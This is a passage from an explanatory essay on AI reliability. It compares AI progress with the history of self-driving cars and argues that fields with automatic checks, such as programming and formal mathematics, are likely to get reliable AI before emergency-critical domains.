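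Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a more basic objection, that neural networks do well near their training data but fail unpredictably far from it, and that more of the same training won't fix this. The evidence supports a narrower claim, since FourCastNet could apply what it learned in one ocean to another, though not what it learned from weak cyclones to severe ones, and reasoning models have improved greatly on unfamiliar games.

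In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus also points out that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance and that nobody has figures for 95% or 99% success. He thinks recent gains owe a lot to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. If he is right, the gains will carry over best to work where such checks exist.

### How far does the self-driving analogy go?

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the next year. Both predictions were badly wrong. Karpathy recalls a faultless demonstration ride in a Google car in about 2014, about six years before Waymo offered driverless rides to the general public. A demonstration consists mostly of common cases, so a good one is little evidence of how the system handles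 rare ones.

The history is also evidence against the view that driverless cars would never work. Karpathy called their deployment minimal in October 2025, but Waymo now has a large commercial service, which it built by limiting where the cars drive and having people help them. Forecasts based on the demonstration ride were years too early, but anyone who assumed that cars must first handle every rare case would have predicted this service too late.

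Software differs from driving in at least three ways. A programmer can run a new program on a test system, where a crash harms nobody. If the program fails, the model can try again. Automatic tests also catch many errors before anyone relies on the result. Karpathy thinks the difference in stakes is smaller than it looks, because a mistake in important software can also do great damage. This applies to a program that controls a hospital's records, but much less to a draft that a person will review first.

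Suppose a model succeeds half the time and a perfect test identifies every correct answer. If attempts succeed or fail independently, at least one of ten will be right 99.9% of the time. But if the model always fails on the same half of tasks, ten attempts do no better than one. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task often all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that real models are partly like this. The test is still useful because the model can report that it has failed instead of delivering a bad answer. But a self-driving car deciding whether to pass a weaving patrol car has only one attempt, and nobody checks its decision first.

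### Where reliable AI is likely to come first

Checking also helps models learn, because reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can score each attempt. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such scoring is possible, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up as much. Severe emergencies provide few attempts to learn from, and it can be unclear afterwards whether a different decision would have saved anyone.

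Mathematics also has the advantage that a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A valid proof of a statement about all numbers rules out rare exceptions. Ordinary software tests can't do this, because they cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

AI could therefore prove new theorems and write most of the world's code while hospitals and robotaxi companies still need people on call for emergencies. Diagnosis will likely fall between these, because a doctor can often order a test to check a model's suggestion. Even in programming, people will probably need to supervise AI for longer where a rare fault could kill someone or where nobody can write a good test for the code.
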